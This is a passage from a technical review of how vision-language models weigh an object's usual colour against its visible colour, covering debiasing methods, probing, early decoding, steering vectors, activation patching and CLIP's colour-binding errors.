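Both models lost about twice as much accuracy in the last row as in the middle one. This does not show that the image route is twice as strong, because the two rows contain different questions, which cover all subjects and not just colour. The groups based on key objects are also much broader than those based on keywords, since there are only 81 kinds of key object but thousands of keywords. The key object also may not be what the question is about. For example, one colour question has the keyword "vase" and the key object "potted plant".

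### What is known of current models

The models in these studies chose from a fixed list of answers, and researchers could count how often "snow" and "white" occurred together in their VQA training data. Researchers usually can't do this for current models, so they have to infer a model's prior from its behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, note that training frequencies are unavailable for the models they tested in 2026.

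The colour task in that study uses the question "What color is the animal in this image?", followed by a list of six colours. The question doesn't name the species, so a model must recognise a flamingo to use its knowledge that flamingos are pink. Without worked examples, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters named the right colour for 91.7% of normally coloured animals and 70.0% of recoloured ones. It scored 100% on plain coloured shapes with the same six colour names, so neither the names nor the answer format explains its errors on the animals.

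Comparing the two sets of animal pictures is fairer than comparing edited photographs with shapes in flat colours, because the shapes are easier. Each set had 120 pictures, and two people independently agreed on the colour in every picture. The gap of almost 22 points is unlikely to be chance, although the test covers only six species. The accuracy score doesn't show whether the wrong answers named the usual colour.

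With 16 worked examples, the same model's accuracy on recoloured animals rose to 96.7%. (The paper's breakdown by model size gives a gain of 15.3 points for this comparison, but only a gain of 26.7 points fits its overall colour score.) Four other models of roughly the same size, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families, also scored 100% on the shapes. They scored between 79 and 84% on the animals, across both sets combined.

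Evidence from the strongest commercial models is less direct. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, compared each model's wrong answers with the answers it gave when the image was missing. Across five commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 42% of the wrong answers matched. If the questions had four options, random errors would match up to a third of the time, so many of these matches could be due to chance. The benchmark also covers many subjects, so the 42% is not a rate for colour questions.

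### How strong the visible colour must be

Probability theory gives a way to combine an expectation with visible evidence. The odds of blue against red, after seeing the picture, are

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence for blue is the probability of seeing that surface if the object is blue, divided by the probability of seeing it if the object is red. Suppose a model has identified the object, and its prior odds of red to blue are 950 to 1 for strawberries and 1 to 1 for cars (illustrative figures). Blue is then more probable than red if the ratio is above 950 for the strawberry or above 1 for the car.

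| Evidence for blue over red | Probability of blue, strawberry | Probability of blue, car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no useful colour) | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 100 to 1 | 9.5% | 99.0% |
| 950 to 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 91.3% | 99.99% |

At 100 to 1, the same surface gives a confident "blue" for the car and a fairly confident "red" for the strawberry.

A language model computes its probabilities from scores, and the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of their odds. The strawberry prior of 950 to 1 therefore puts the score for "red" about 6.9 above the score for "blue", and the visible colour has to shift the difference by more than that to make "blue" more likely. If each patch of surface independently favoured blue by only 2 to 1, nine patches would give 512 to 1, which is too little, but ten would give 1,024 to 1, which is enough. Real patches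 share the same lighting and are far from independent, so more would be needed. Still, a fully recoloured object that fills much of the frame should usually provide enough evidence to overcome even a strong prior.

This leads to two predictions. Models should miss colour changes mainly on objects with a strong usual colour. On those objects, they should also miss more changes as the visible colour weakens, for instance because it is pale, badly lit or confined to a small area. The second prediction can't identify the cause by itself, since a model that reads colour poorly would also do worse on pale objects. But a model that reads colour poorly should make similar mistakes on cars and strawberries, whereas one with a strong prior should tend to mistakenly call strawberries "red". The partly coloured drawings used by Nemitz and colleagues can test both predictions.

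A model that used only the object's category would answer "red" for the strawberry in every row of the table, however vivid the blue. Errors that disappear as the colour gets stronger therefore suggest that the model uses colour but gives too much weight to its prior for the object's usual colour.

The first prediction may not hold exactly in practice. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models named the colours of computer-generated objects, each shown in 957 colours. The names varied considerably with the object, even though the set included cubes, mugs and sofas, which have no strong usual colour. Differences in shading between a cube and a sofa might explain some of this. Objects without a usual colour are therefore useful for comparison, but they aren't perfectly neutral.

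### When a prior is useful

If a strawberry is in very dim light, "red" is a sensible guess about its colour, for a model or a person. People's knowledge of an object even affects how its colour looks to them, an effect psychologists call memory colour. Relying on the usual colour becomes a shortcut when the model answers with it even though the visible colour is clear enough to answer the question.

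Whether a prior is reasonable also depends on where the pictures come from. Odds of 950 to 1 may suit photographs in general, but they are badly wrong for a test in which half the strawberries are blue. A prior might also raise a model's average accuracy but cause dangerous errors in rare cases. Lin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that relies on common patterns about traffic lights and so misjudges their state in abnormal lighting.

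Removing everything a model infers from the question would therefore discard useful information too. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "good" language context from "bad" language bias. The words "what color" help by limiting the possible answers to colours, but the link from "bananas" to "yellow" misleads the model when the bananas in the picture are green.

Their method tries to remove the second and keep the first. It trains three branches of the model together, one on the question alone, one on the picture alone and one on both. At test time it scores every answer twice, once normally and once with the picture's contribution blocked, and subtracts the blocked score from the normal one. Suppose "yellow" scores 5 and "green" scores 4 with the picture, while "yellow" scores 4 and "green" scores 1 with the question alone. The differences are 1 for "yellow"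 and 3 for "green", so the answer becomes "green". The combined branch still receives the question, so it can still restrict the answers to colours.

Subtracting the direct effect of the question raised UpDown's accuracy on the second version of VQA-CP from 39.7% to 53.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 91.2%. In the "other" category, which includes colour, it fell slightly, from 46.1% to 45.0%. The method suits the banana example, but there is no evidence in these results that it helped with colour. It also removes only the direct effect of the question, so a model can still recognise a banana in the picture and infer "yellow" from that.

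Si and colleagues object more generally to results on VQA-CP. The common answers in training are nearly the reverse of those in the test, so a method can score higher simply by avoiding answers that were common in training. They tested LMH, which gives less weight to training examples whose answer is easy to guess from the type of question. It raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP by about 10 points but lowered its average on the nine VQA-VS test sets by one point. Dancette and colleagues found similar results on VQA-CE, where seven such methods changed UpDown's accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.5 points.

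### Training on altered pictures and questions

Another approach is to add training examples in which the usual answer is wrong. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) did this in *MUTANT* by altering the training questions and pictures of VQA-CP. For colour questions, they inverted the red, green and blue values of the object and replaced the answer with the new colour, so a pure yellow banana becomes blue. They also removed objects from pictures, negated questions, swapped words, and hid the object's name in some questions. If hiding the name left the colour unknown, the right answer became "color", which teaches the model what kind of answer to expect without tying that answer to an object.

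The full method adds three training aids. The first rewards the model for placing a question and picture close to the meaning of the right answer, the second teaches it which answers suit each type of question, and the third compares its answers before and after an alteration. The table shows LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP.

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Other (includes colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
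| Original examples only | 46.2% | 42.8% | 55.5% |
| Altered examples added | 59.7% | 73.2% | 59.3% |
| Full method | 69.5% | 93.2% | 57.8% |
| Full method, altered pictures only | 64.9% | 85.7% | 53.8% |

The overall gain is large, but again it comes mostly from yes/no questions. Adding the altered examples raised the score for the category that includes colour by 3.8 points, but the full method kept only part of that gain. Adding altered pictures alone lowered the score below its starting point. Recoloured pictures may still help with colour questions. They made up only 30,759 of about 680,000 altered examples, and *MUTANT* reports no separate score for colour questions, so losses on other questions could hide an improvement.

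Gokhale and colleagues stress that they created the examples without using knowledge of the test answers. Si and colleagues object that such methods still benefit from VQA-CP's design, because the new examples even out how often each answer appears in training. On the ordinary VQA dataset, where answers that are common in training are also common in the test, the full method lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 74.2% to 70.2%. Carragher and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained newer models on edited pictures.

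## How the visible colour and the usual colour compete inside the model

When a model calls a blue strawberry "red", information about the blue may have been lost before reaching the language model, or it may have been available there without determining the answer. The answer is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes between the picture and the answer.

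### Looking for the colour in the visual tokens

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) introduces VELens, a method for checking whether a model's visual tokens contain the right answer to a question about an object's colour, material or shape. The paper applies VELens to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B (also known as LLaVA-NeXT 7B).

The language model in a VLM is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector of every token. In both models, the visual tokens come before the question, and a token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The vectors of the visual tokens therefore depend only on the picture at every layer.

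VELens starts with the visual tokens that cover the object. At each layer, it multiplies their vectors by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary for each patch of the object. VELens then compares the right colour word with its rivals:

score = rival colour words ranked below the right one / all rival colour words

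There are eleven colours, each with four spellings (with or without a capital letter and a leading space), so the right colour is compared with 40 spellings of the other colours. If the right colour is blue and its highest-ranked spelling ranks above 36 of those 40, the patch scores 0.9. Averaging over the object's patches gives one number per layer.

The last step is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests what information a model's activations contain. This probe uses a colour's list of layer scores to predict whether the object has that colour, with human annotations as the correct answers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both probes give a positive result.

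On new pictures, the colour probe scores a colour that the object has higher than one it lacks about 97% of the time for LLaVA and 94% for Qwen.

### How many errors occur although the evidence is there

Veikherman and colleagues asked the two models about objects in about 6,000 photographs, listing the possible answers in each question. They then applied VELens to the questions the models got wrong and found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, across colour, material and shape questions combined.

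A probe can make mistakes, so they also worked out a lower bound. Let u be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and m the share in which the probe finds none. In the remaining errors, 1 − u of the total, the evidence really is missing, and the probe correctly reports this in some share q of them. It may also overlook evidence elsewhere, so m is at least q(1 − u). Rearranging gives

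u ≥ 1 − m/q

Nobody knows which errors lack the evidence, so q can't be measured directly. Veikherman and colleagues instead used the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object, at a level that still leaves the answer visible. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the resulting bound is 77.5%, which implies a q of about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

These bounds hold only if the probe reports missing evidence at least as reliably when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is noisy. This assumption is plausible but untested. If the probe often detects "red" in a strawberry whose colour the model failed to encode, the true share could be below the bound.

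Even when an "encoded" verdict is correct, the right colour may not rank first. The score compares the right colour with all the alternatives together, so "blue" can score 0.9 while "red" ranks above it. The visual tokens then contain evidence for the right answer but stronger evidence for the wrong one. Some errors may also be disagreements over colour names. The annotations count beige as white and tan as brown, so a model that calls a beige sofa "brown" is marked wrong.

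Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by making the models attend more to the object. They increased the attention weights from each word of the question to the object's visual tokens by a factor of about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that VELens detects something the model can use. However, most of the errors with evidence remained, and the change made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

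The photographs were natural, with no colour swaps, so a model that relied on the usual colour would go wrong only on exceptions like a green banana. The 84.4% and 70.0% figures therefore mostly describe other kinds of error. They don't measure how often the model had the visible colour available when it answered with the usual one.

### Recovering the usual colour from a greyscale picture

The visual tokens may also contain the object's usual colour, even if the picture doesn't show it. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the colour from pictures of 708 kinds of object and evening out their brightness. They trained probes on the activations of several image encoders to predict which of ten colours each object usually has.

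The probes were right for 41.5% of objects with CLIP, 42.4% with SigLIP and 43.8% with DINOv2. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would have scored 14%. On the original colour pictures, probes using the same encoders were right for 76 to 82% of objects.

A probe tested on bananas was trained without them, so it couldn't have memorised which colour goes with each object. It must have used something that bananas share with other yellow things. This could be a learned association with yellow or a simpler regularity, such as a texture or type of object that often goes with one colour. DINOv2 learns from images without text, so captions aren't needed to produce the effect.

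The probes' colour predictions depend on what the object appears to be. Chen and colleagues trained another set of probes to name the object and compared the two predictions. In the later layers of most encoders, the predicted colour was the usual colour of the predicted object in roughly 55 to 65% of cases, even when the predicted object was wrong.

The same information reaches the language model. In three VLMs (Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma), probes on the visual tokens recovered the usual colour for 41 to 43% of the greyscale objects. When asked what colour the object in the picture was, the models answered "gray" for only 15 to 23% of objects. Some of the other answers were probably the objects' usual colours, though "white" or "black" would also be a reasonable answer for a very light or dark object.

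The results from VELens have two possible explanations. If a model's visual tokens favour "red" for a red strawberry, the reason may be the red surface or the strawberry shape. Adding noise to the object damages both, so the noise test doesn't separate them. A colour swap does, because the surface and the shape then suggest different colour words. If a probe finds "blue" in a blue strawberry, it must have used the surface.

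### When the question asks for the usual colour

A model that relied on object identity should easily name the usual colour of strawberries. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models about objects' usual colours using the word "most", and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* did so using "usually", with both original and recoloured pictures. The table gives the share of answers that named the usual colour.

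| Model | Wording | Original picture | Recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | most | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | most | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus Pro-7B | most | 84.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | usually | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | usually | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | usually | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | usually | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | usually | 93.0% | 44.6% |

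Recolouring the object lowered every model's score by at least 39 points, and the wrong answers were often the colour in the picture. A model that used only the object's category would have scored the same in both columns. For these small models and these plain, fully recoloured objects, the results rule out a strict object-identity shortcut. The models more often make the opposite error, reporting the visible colour when asked for the usual one.

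The high scores on the original pictures are weak evidence that the models recalled the usual colour, because a model that misread "usually" and gave the colour in the picture would also answer "red".

The drop may also occur because the model misunderstands which colour to name. VQA training consists largely of questions about the picture provided, so a model may treat any colour question as being about that picture and report "blue". The drop therefore doesn't prove that visible colour is intrinsically stronger than remembered colour. Within a family, the larger model did better, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 34 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which is about the same size.

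### Following the answer through the layers

The model's answer takes shape at the last token of the prompt, where the language model predicts the next word. Golovanevsky and colleagues tracked it with early decoding, which uses the output matrix in the same way as VELens but applies it to the last token:

word scores at layer l = W · norm(h)

Here h is the last token's vector after layer l, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W is the output matrix. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

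When the models were asked about "this" strawberry and the object was recoloured, the visible colour was more probable than the usual colour by the middle layers and usually stayed so. The probability of the usual colour still rose slightly in the middle to late layers. When the question was about "most" strawberries, the probability of the usual colour rose in those layers, then often fell below that of the visible colour near the final layer. The more probable of the two colours changed at least once in 58% of these cases in LLaVA-Next, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus Pro.

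Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, applied early decoding to ten models and asked directly for the colour of recoloured objects. They recorded the layer at which the visible colour first overtook the usual one and stayed ahead in the next layer. On average, this crossover came 36% of the way through Janus Pro, 40% through LLaVA-Next and 71% through Qwen2-VL-7B. Compared with smaller models in the same family, it came earlier in Qwen2-VL-72B (57%) and the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 (37%, against 66% in the 8-billion-parameter version), but later in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 (52%, against 42% in the smaller version).

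An early crossover didn't make a model more reliable, and the size of the visible colour's final lead was a better guide to reliability. LLaVA-OneVision crossed at 60% and had the visible colour ahead at the last layer in 96% of cases, while LLaVA-Next crossed much earlier but had it ahead in only 82%.

Decoding a middle layer's vector early can mislead, because that vector isn't meant to go straight to the output. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from three VLMs answering yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Their middle layers seem to have favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed. The right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 68 to 91% of errors, but this happened in nearly all the errors where the right answer was "yes" and in under 5% of those where it was "no". The high overall figure therefore may not mean that the models computed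 the right answer and later discarded it.

Zhang also copied middle-layer vectors from questions the model had answered correctly into questions it had got wrong, and almost no answers changed. This is weaker evidence against those layers controlling the answer than it seems, because Zhang used only pairs with opposite right answers. If the model had wrongly said "no", the copied vector came from a question where it had correctly said "no", so copying it would be unlikely to produce "yes" even if that layer fully controlled the answer.

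### Changing the answer with a steering vector

To find out whether activations cause an answer, researchers have to change them. Golovanevsky and colleagues did so with a steering vector, a fixed vector that they add to the model's activations while it runs. They showed each recoloured object twice, once with the "this" question and once with the "most" question, and averaged the difference at the last token:

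S = (1/D) · Σ (h_this − h_most)

The sum runs over D recoloured pictures, and each layer has its own S. Adding S pushes the model towards the visible colour:

new h = h + S

Subtracting it pushes the model towards the usual colour. The best results came from doing this over several consecutive layers.

| Model | Usual to visible colour | Layers | Visible to usual colour | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
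| LLaVA-Next-7B | 89.9% | 16–19 | 57.2% | 11–18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6% | 18–21 | 56.8% | 17–22 |
| Janus Pro-7B | 94.0% | 17–20 | 46.3% | 16–19 |

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested the vectors only on inputs that the model had first got wrong. On average, the vectors changed the answer from the usual colour to the visible one for 92.5% of those inputs.

The same vector is used for every object, whether the picture shows a blue strawberry or an orange elephant, so it can't supply the right colour itself. The visible colour must still be available when the vector is added, either at the last token or in the visual tokens that later layers can draw on. The effect on attention supports the second possibility. Adding the vector raised the share of LLaVA-Next's attention that went to the image by as much as 40 points, whereas changing "most" to "this" in the question raised it by 13.

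Steering can switch the model's answer from one colour to the other, but that doesn't show what normally determines which colour it names. The vector comes from the contrast between two questions, so it may work by making the model behave as if it had received the "this" question. A model that names the usual colour even after interpreting a "this" question correctly might need a different correction.

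### Which parts of the model produce the usual colour

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* looks for the components responsible in the five models it tested with "here" and "usually" questions. It mostly studies attention heads. Each layer has several, and each head copies information from some tokens to others. The study also covers the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately.

The main technique is activation patching. The researchers ran a model twice on the same recoloured picture, once with each question, and saved the activations at the last token. They then reran it with one question, replacing a single component's output with the output saved from the other question. If the answer moves towards the other question's answer, that component carries information that helps decide between the two answers.

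They measured the movement with a restoration score:

R = (d_patched − d_target) / (d_source − d_target)

d is the score for the usual colour minus the score for the visible colour. The target is the run that receives the patch, and the source is the run that supplies it. Suppose d is +2 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "here" question. If patching one head from "here" into "usually" lowers d from +2 to −1, then R = (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5, which means the patch moved d halfway from its target value to its source value.

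The researchers patched the last token's whole vector one layer at a time and found that the decision forms over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52 and 76% of the way through the network. Patches from the "here" run changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patches in the opposite direction. The researchers infer that the visible colour is available first and that the usual colour requires further processing.

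Most individual heads had almost no effect. The researchers selected heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average along the main direction of variation, or 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads. They called a head "promoting" if patching it moved the answer towards the source run, and "suppressing" if patching moved it away.

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but the model might give the same answer without it. The researchers therefore also set the output of all the promoting heads to zero at the last token. The table shows how often this replaced the right answer with the competing colour.

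| Model | Heads removed | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these few heads, a model asked for the usual colour mostly gives the visible one, but its answers about the visible colour hardly change. Removing the suppressing heads instead changed at most 19.2% of the "usually" answers, so losing some heads doesn't by itself explain the effect. In some models, the effect also depends heavily on one head. Removing one head from PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers, whereas removing any one head from Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed at most 9.4%.

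Some of the later heads seem to write a colour directly into the last token's vector, while the earlier heads seem to control what information reaches the later layers. When the researchers converted the difference between a head's outputs for the two questions into word scores, the visible colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of cases for those later heads, but rarely for the earlier ones. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads attended less to the image when the question said "usually". In PaliGemma, they attended to it about equally for both questions, so what they took from it must have changed.

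MLP blocks mattered less in most of the models, although removing the promoting ones from Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 74.0% of its "usually" answers.

The researchers conclude that models follow the visible colour by default and need these heads to override it. But the way they chose the heads favours that conclusion. They compared two questions about one picture, which picks out components that respond to the difference between "usually" and "here". Such components may have little to do with reading the colour, so it is less surprising that models can still answer the "here" question without them.

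A second experiment in the same study identified heads that respond to the colour in the picture by keeping the question fixed and comparing the original picture with the recoloured one. Removing these heads gave a more mixed result.

| Model | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
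| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT, a sizeable share of the answers about the visible colour also depend on a small set of heads. These answers are still more robust in this test than answers about the usual colour were in the main test, since no model lost more than 40.6% of its "here" answers. But the gap is much smaller than 68 to 96% against 0.8 to 7.5%.

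The heads from the main experiment aren't specific to colour. The researchers repeated that experiment with pictures that defy other expectations, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the promoting heads changed 38 to 59% of the answers about what is usual and 4 to 14% of those about the picture, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable cases. These heads might retrieve general knowledge about objects. They might also pass on the instruction in the word "usually", in which case removing them would make the model answer as though the word weren't there. The researchers acknowledge that the two questions may differ in this way, and they propose varying the question and the picture together to separate the effects.

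### Whether the same process explains wrong answers

The patching results cover only recoloured objects for which the model answered both questions correctly, naming the visible colour for "here" and the usual colour for "usually". Of 467 objects, this left 212 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 73 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The results therefore exclude the error that the object-identity shortcut is supposed to explain, such as calling a blue strawberry "red" in answer to the "here" question.

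Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, had a similar problem with a different kind of edit. They changed only one object, attribute or relationship in a photograph, then patched activations from the original picture into the run on the edited one. They studied LLaVA-1.5 7B and InstructBLIP 7B, and kept only cases in which the model answered correctly on the original picture and stopped giving that answer after the edit. If the edit turns a red car green, this keeps the cases in which the model noticed the change and stopped answering "red", and excludes those in which it still answers "red".

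In those cases, information about objects mattered most in layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relationships in layers 9 to 15. This order would allow a model to recognise a strawberry before determining its colour, but it doesn't show that recognising the strawberry influences the colour the model reports.

One analysis in V-SEAM does use wrong answers. For each attention head, Wang, Hu and Jiang replaced its output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Some heads were harmful, meaning the right answer became more likely without them. Many of the same heads were harmful for questions about objects, attributes and relationships, which suggests a general source of error rather than one tied to usual colours.

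Nooralahzadeh and colleagues come closest to studying the relevant failures. They divided the recoloured pictures in Visual CounterFact into those where the visible colour had the higher score at the last layer and those where the usual colour did. They then tested whether the visible colour was less well encoded in the second group. Probes could read the visible colour from a layer about 10% of the way through each of the seven smaller models. The probes' average confidence in that colour differed by less than 0.03 between the groups. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the visible colour equally well whether they succeed or fail, and that the failures happen later, when the two colours compete.

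The grouping is too unclear to support that conclusion, because a model can score the usual colour higher and still answer correctly. InternVL2 with 8 billion parameters gave the usual colour the higher score in 212 of 493 cases, or 43%. Yet Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the same model answered correctly on 83.6% of the 293 pictures they tested from this set, so more than half of its supposed failures were probably correct answers. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the visible colour also ranked only between 69th and 559th among all possible next words, so the models were probably about to produce some other word, such as "The". If the "failure" group consists largely of correct answers, we should expect the colour to be encoded equally well in both groups.

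The groups are cleaner for some other models but much smaller. LLaVA-OneVision had only 22 cases in which the usual colour was ahead, so a small difference in encoding would be hard to detect.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching. During the run on the blue strawberry, they replaced every token's vector at a layer near the crossover with the corresponding vector from the run on the original red one. In the nine models they tested, this changed 60 to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the visual tokens' vectors had nearly as large an effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens' vectors changed at most 2% of the answers.

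This is good evidence that the visual tokens still carry the colour at that depth and that the model uses it, but not that a prior has overridden the visible colour. The replacement vectors come from a picture of a red strawberry, so a model that simply reads the colour should also output "red".

Replacing only the last token's vector changed 0 to 1% of answers, even though early decoding at that token already favoured the visible colour. Later layers can presumably copy the colour from the visual tokens again, so the answer isn't yet fixed at the crossover. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found large effects at the last token in later layers, after more of the information needed for the answer had reached it.

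Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the most direct test on real errors by trying to correct them. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for recoloured and original pictures, then added it to the activations of every token in an early layer. This raised InternVL2's accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%. A version that adjusted only selected features of the activations reached 87.4%. It corrected 14 of the model's roughly 48 errors, leaving about 70% of them, and made 3 correct answers wrong. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, the best gains were 2.0 and 3.4 percentage points.

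The corrected answers show that the colour was recoverable in at least some failures. The remaining errors are ambiguous because the colour may have been missing, the vector may have been too crude, or the model may have confused two similar hues. A more specific test would be to remove the promoting heads found in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* when a model wrongly answers "red" to the "here" question. If the answer then became "blue", the heads that help a model recall an object's usual colour would also be responsible for this error.

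## Errors of binding, and cases where colour overrides identity

A model can name the wrong colour because it has assigned a neighbouring object's colour to the one in question. It can also name the wrong object because it has relied too heavily on colour. The object-identity shortcut explains neither error, and in the second, colour influences the category the model names rather than the reverse.

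### A lemon beside an aubergine

The clearest binding errors come from CLIP, the model whose image encoder LLaVA uses. CLIP answers a question by scoring how well a picture matches several captions, rather than by generating text. The captions might be "In this picture, the color of the lemon is yellow" and the same sentence ending in "purple". *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on 494 pictures, each showing two fruits or vegetables side by side, and asked for the colour of one. For a lemon beside an aubergine, CLIP called the lemon purple and the aubergine yellow.

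When a picture contained one object, CLIP chose the right colour from five options 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time.

The object-identity shortcut would have given the right answer here, because lemons are usually yellow. A simple failure of binding doesn't explain the result either. If CLIP had registered yellow and purple but not which object had which, it would have been right about half the time. It was nearly always wrong, so something must favour the wrong colour.

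Yamada and colleagues call this effect Concept Association Bias. They propose that CLIP treats the picture and the caption as two unordered collections of concepts and prefers the caption that covers more of the picture:

1. The picture contains a lemon, an aubergine, yellow and purple.
2. The word "lemon" in the caption covers the lemon. Because CLIP associates lemons with yellow, the word also covers the yellow.
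3. The aubergine and the purple remain uncovered.
4. Adding "yellow" to the caption covers nothing new. Adding "purple" covers the purple and, by association, part of the aubergine, so this caption fits the whole picture better.

If this is right, unusual colours should remove the preference for the wrong answer. For a red lemon beside a green aubergine, the word "lemon" doesn't already convey red, so "red" and "green" each add information about the picture. On such generated pictures, CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, close to guessing between the two. Recolouring the original photographs gave a similar pattern, so the effect isn't limited to generated pictures.

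The prediction held, although the researchers inferred the mechanism from CLIP's answers rather than its activations. Knowledge of usual colours contributes to the error, but it pushes CLIP away from the lemon's usual colour.

The bias also seems to affect CLIP's answers about ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from a standard VQA dataset and judged that about half were due to the bias. In one, CLIP called a banana black in a picture that also contained some black-and-white portraits.

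### How the bias varies between models

To compare models, Yamada and colleagues define a bias score:

score = (share naming the other object's colour − share naming the right colour + 1) / 2

A model that always names the other object's colour scores 1, and one that is always right scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the two answers are equally common.

| Model and how it scores answers | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
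|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, compares separate picture and text vectors | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.961 |
| BLIP, compares separate vectors | 8.6% | 87.9% | 0.896 |
| BLIP, processes picture and text together | 12.3% | 84.1% | 0.859 |
| BLIP, generates a caption | 43.8% | 47.1% | 0.516 |
| BLIP-2 with a FlanT5 language model | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.386 |
| OFA, generates text | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.111 |

The bias is strongest in models that encode a picture and a caption as separate vectors and then compare them, as CLIP learned to do in its contrastive training. It is weakest in OFA, which learned only by predicting text one token at a time. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't conclude from the table that the training method is the cause. The three BLIP rows are a closer comparison because they use different parts of one model, and there too the bias is much weaker when the model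 generates text.

A low score doesn't prove that a model binds colours correctly, because these fruits all had their usual colours. A model that ignored the picture's colours and answered "yellow" for every lemon would score close to 0.

To reduce the bias, Yamada and colleagues added a layer to CLIP that processes the picture and text together, then trained that layer on VQA. The bias score fell from 0.961 to 0.371, but on fruit in unusual colours the new model named the right colour only 21.6% of the time, about half as often as the original CLIP. It named the other object's colour 7.7% of the time, so about 71% of its answers were colours that neither object had. The researchers suggest that the training mainly taught the model which colours and objects usually go together. The training may therefore have replaced a binding error with something close to the object-identity shortcut.

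### Colour binding in diffusion classifiers

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from a picture using a caption. A diffusion classifier uses such a generator to choose between captions. It adds noise to a picture, has the generator predict that noise given each caption, and picks the caption with the smallest prediction error.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-fruit test to compare a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder.

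| Fruit colours | Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | OpenCLIP | 11.2% | 86.7% | 0.878 |
| Usual | Diffusion classifier | 21.2% | 64.0% | 0.714 |
| Unusual | OpenCLIP | 61.9% | 36.1% | 0.371 |
| Unusual | Diffusion classifier | 61.5% | 33.9% | 0.362 |

Both models usually named the wrong object's colour when the fruits looked normal, and both did far better when the fruits did not look normal. On normal fruit, the diffusion classifier named the wrong object's colour 64.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for OpenCLIP. This gap overstates the diffusion classifier's advantage, because it also named more colours that belonged to neither object. Among answers that named one of the two colours present, it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 11% for OpenCLIP.

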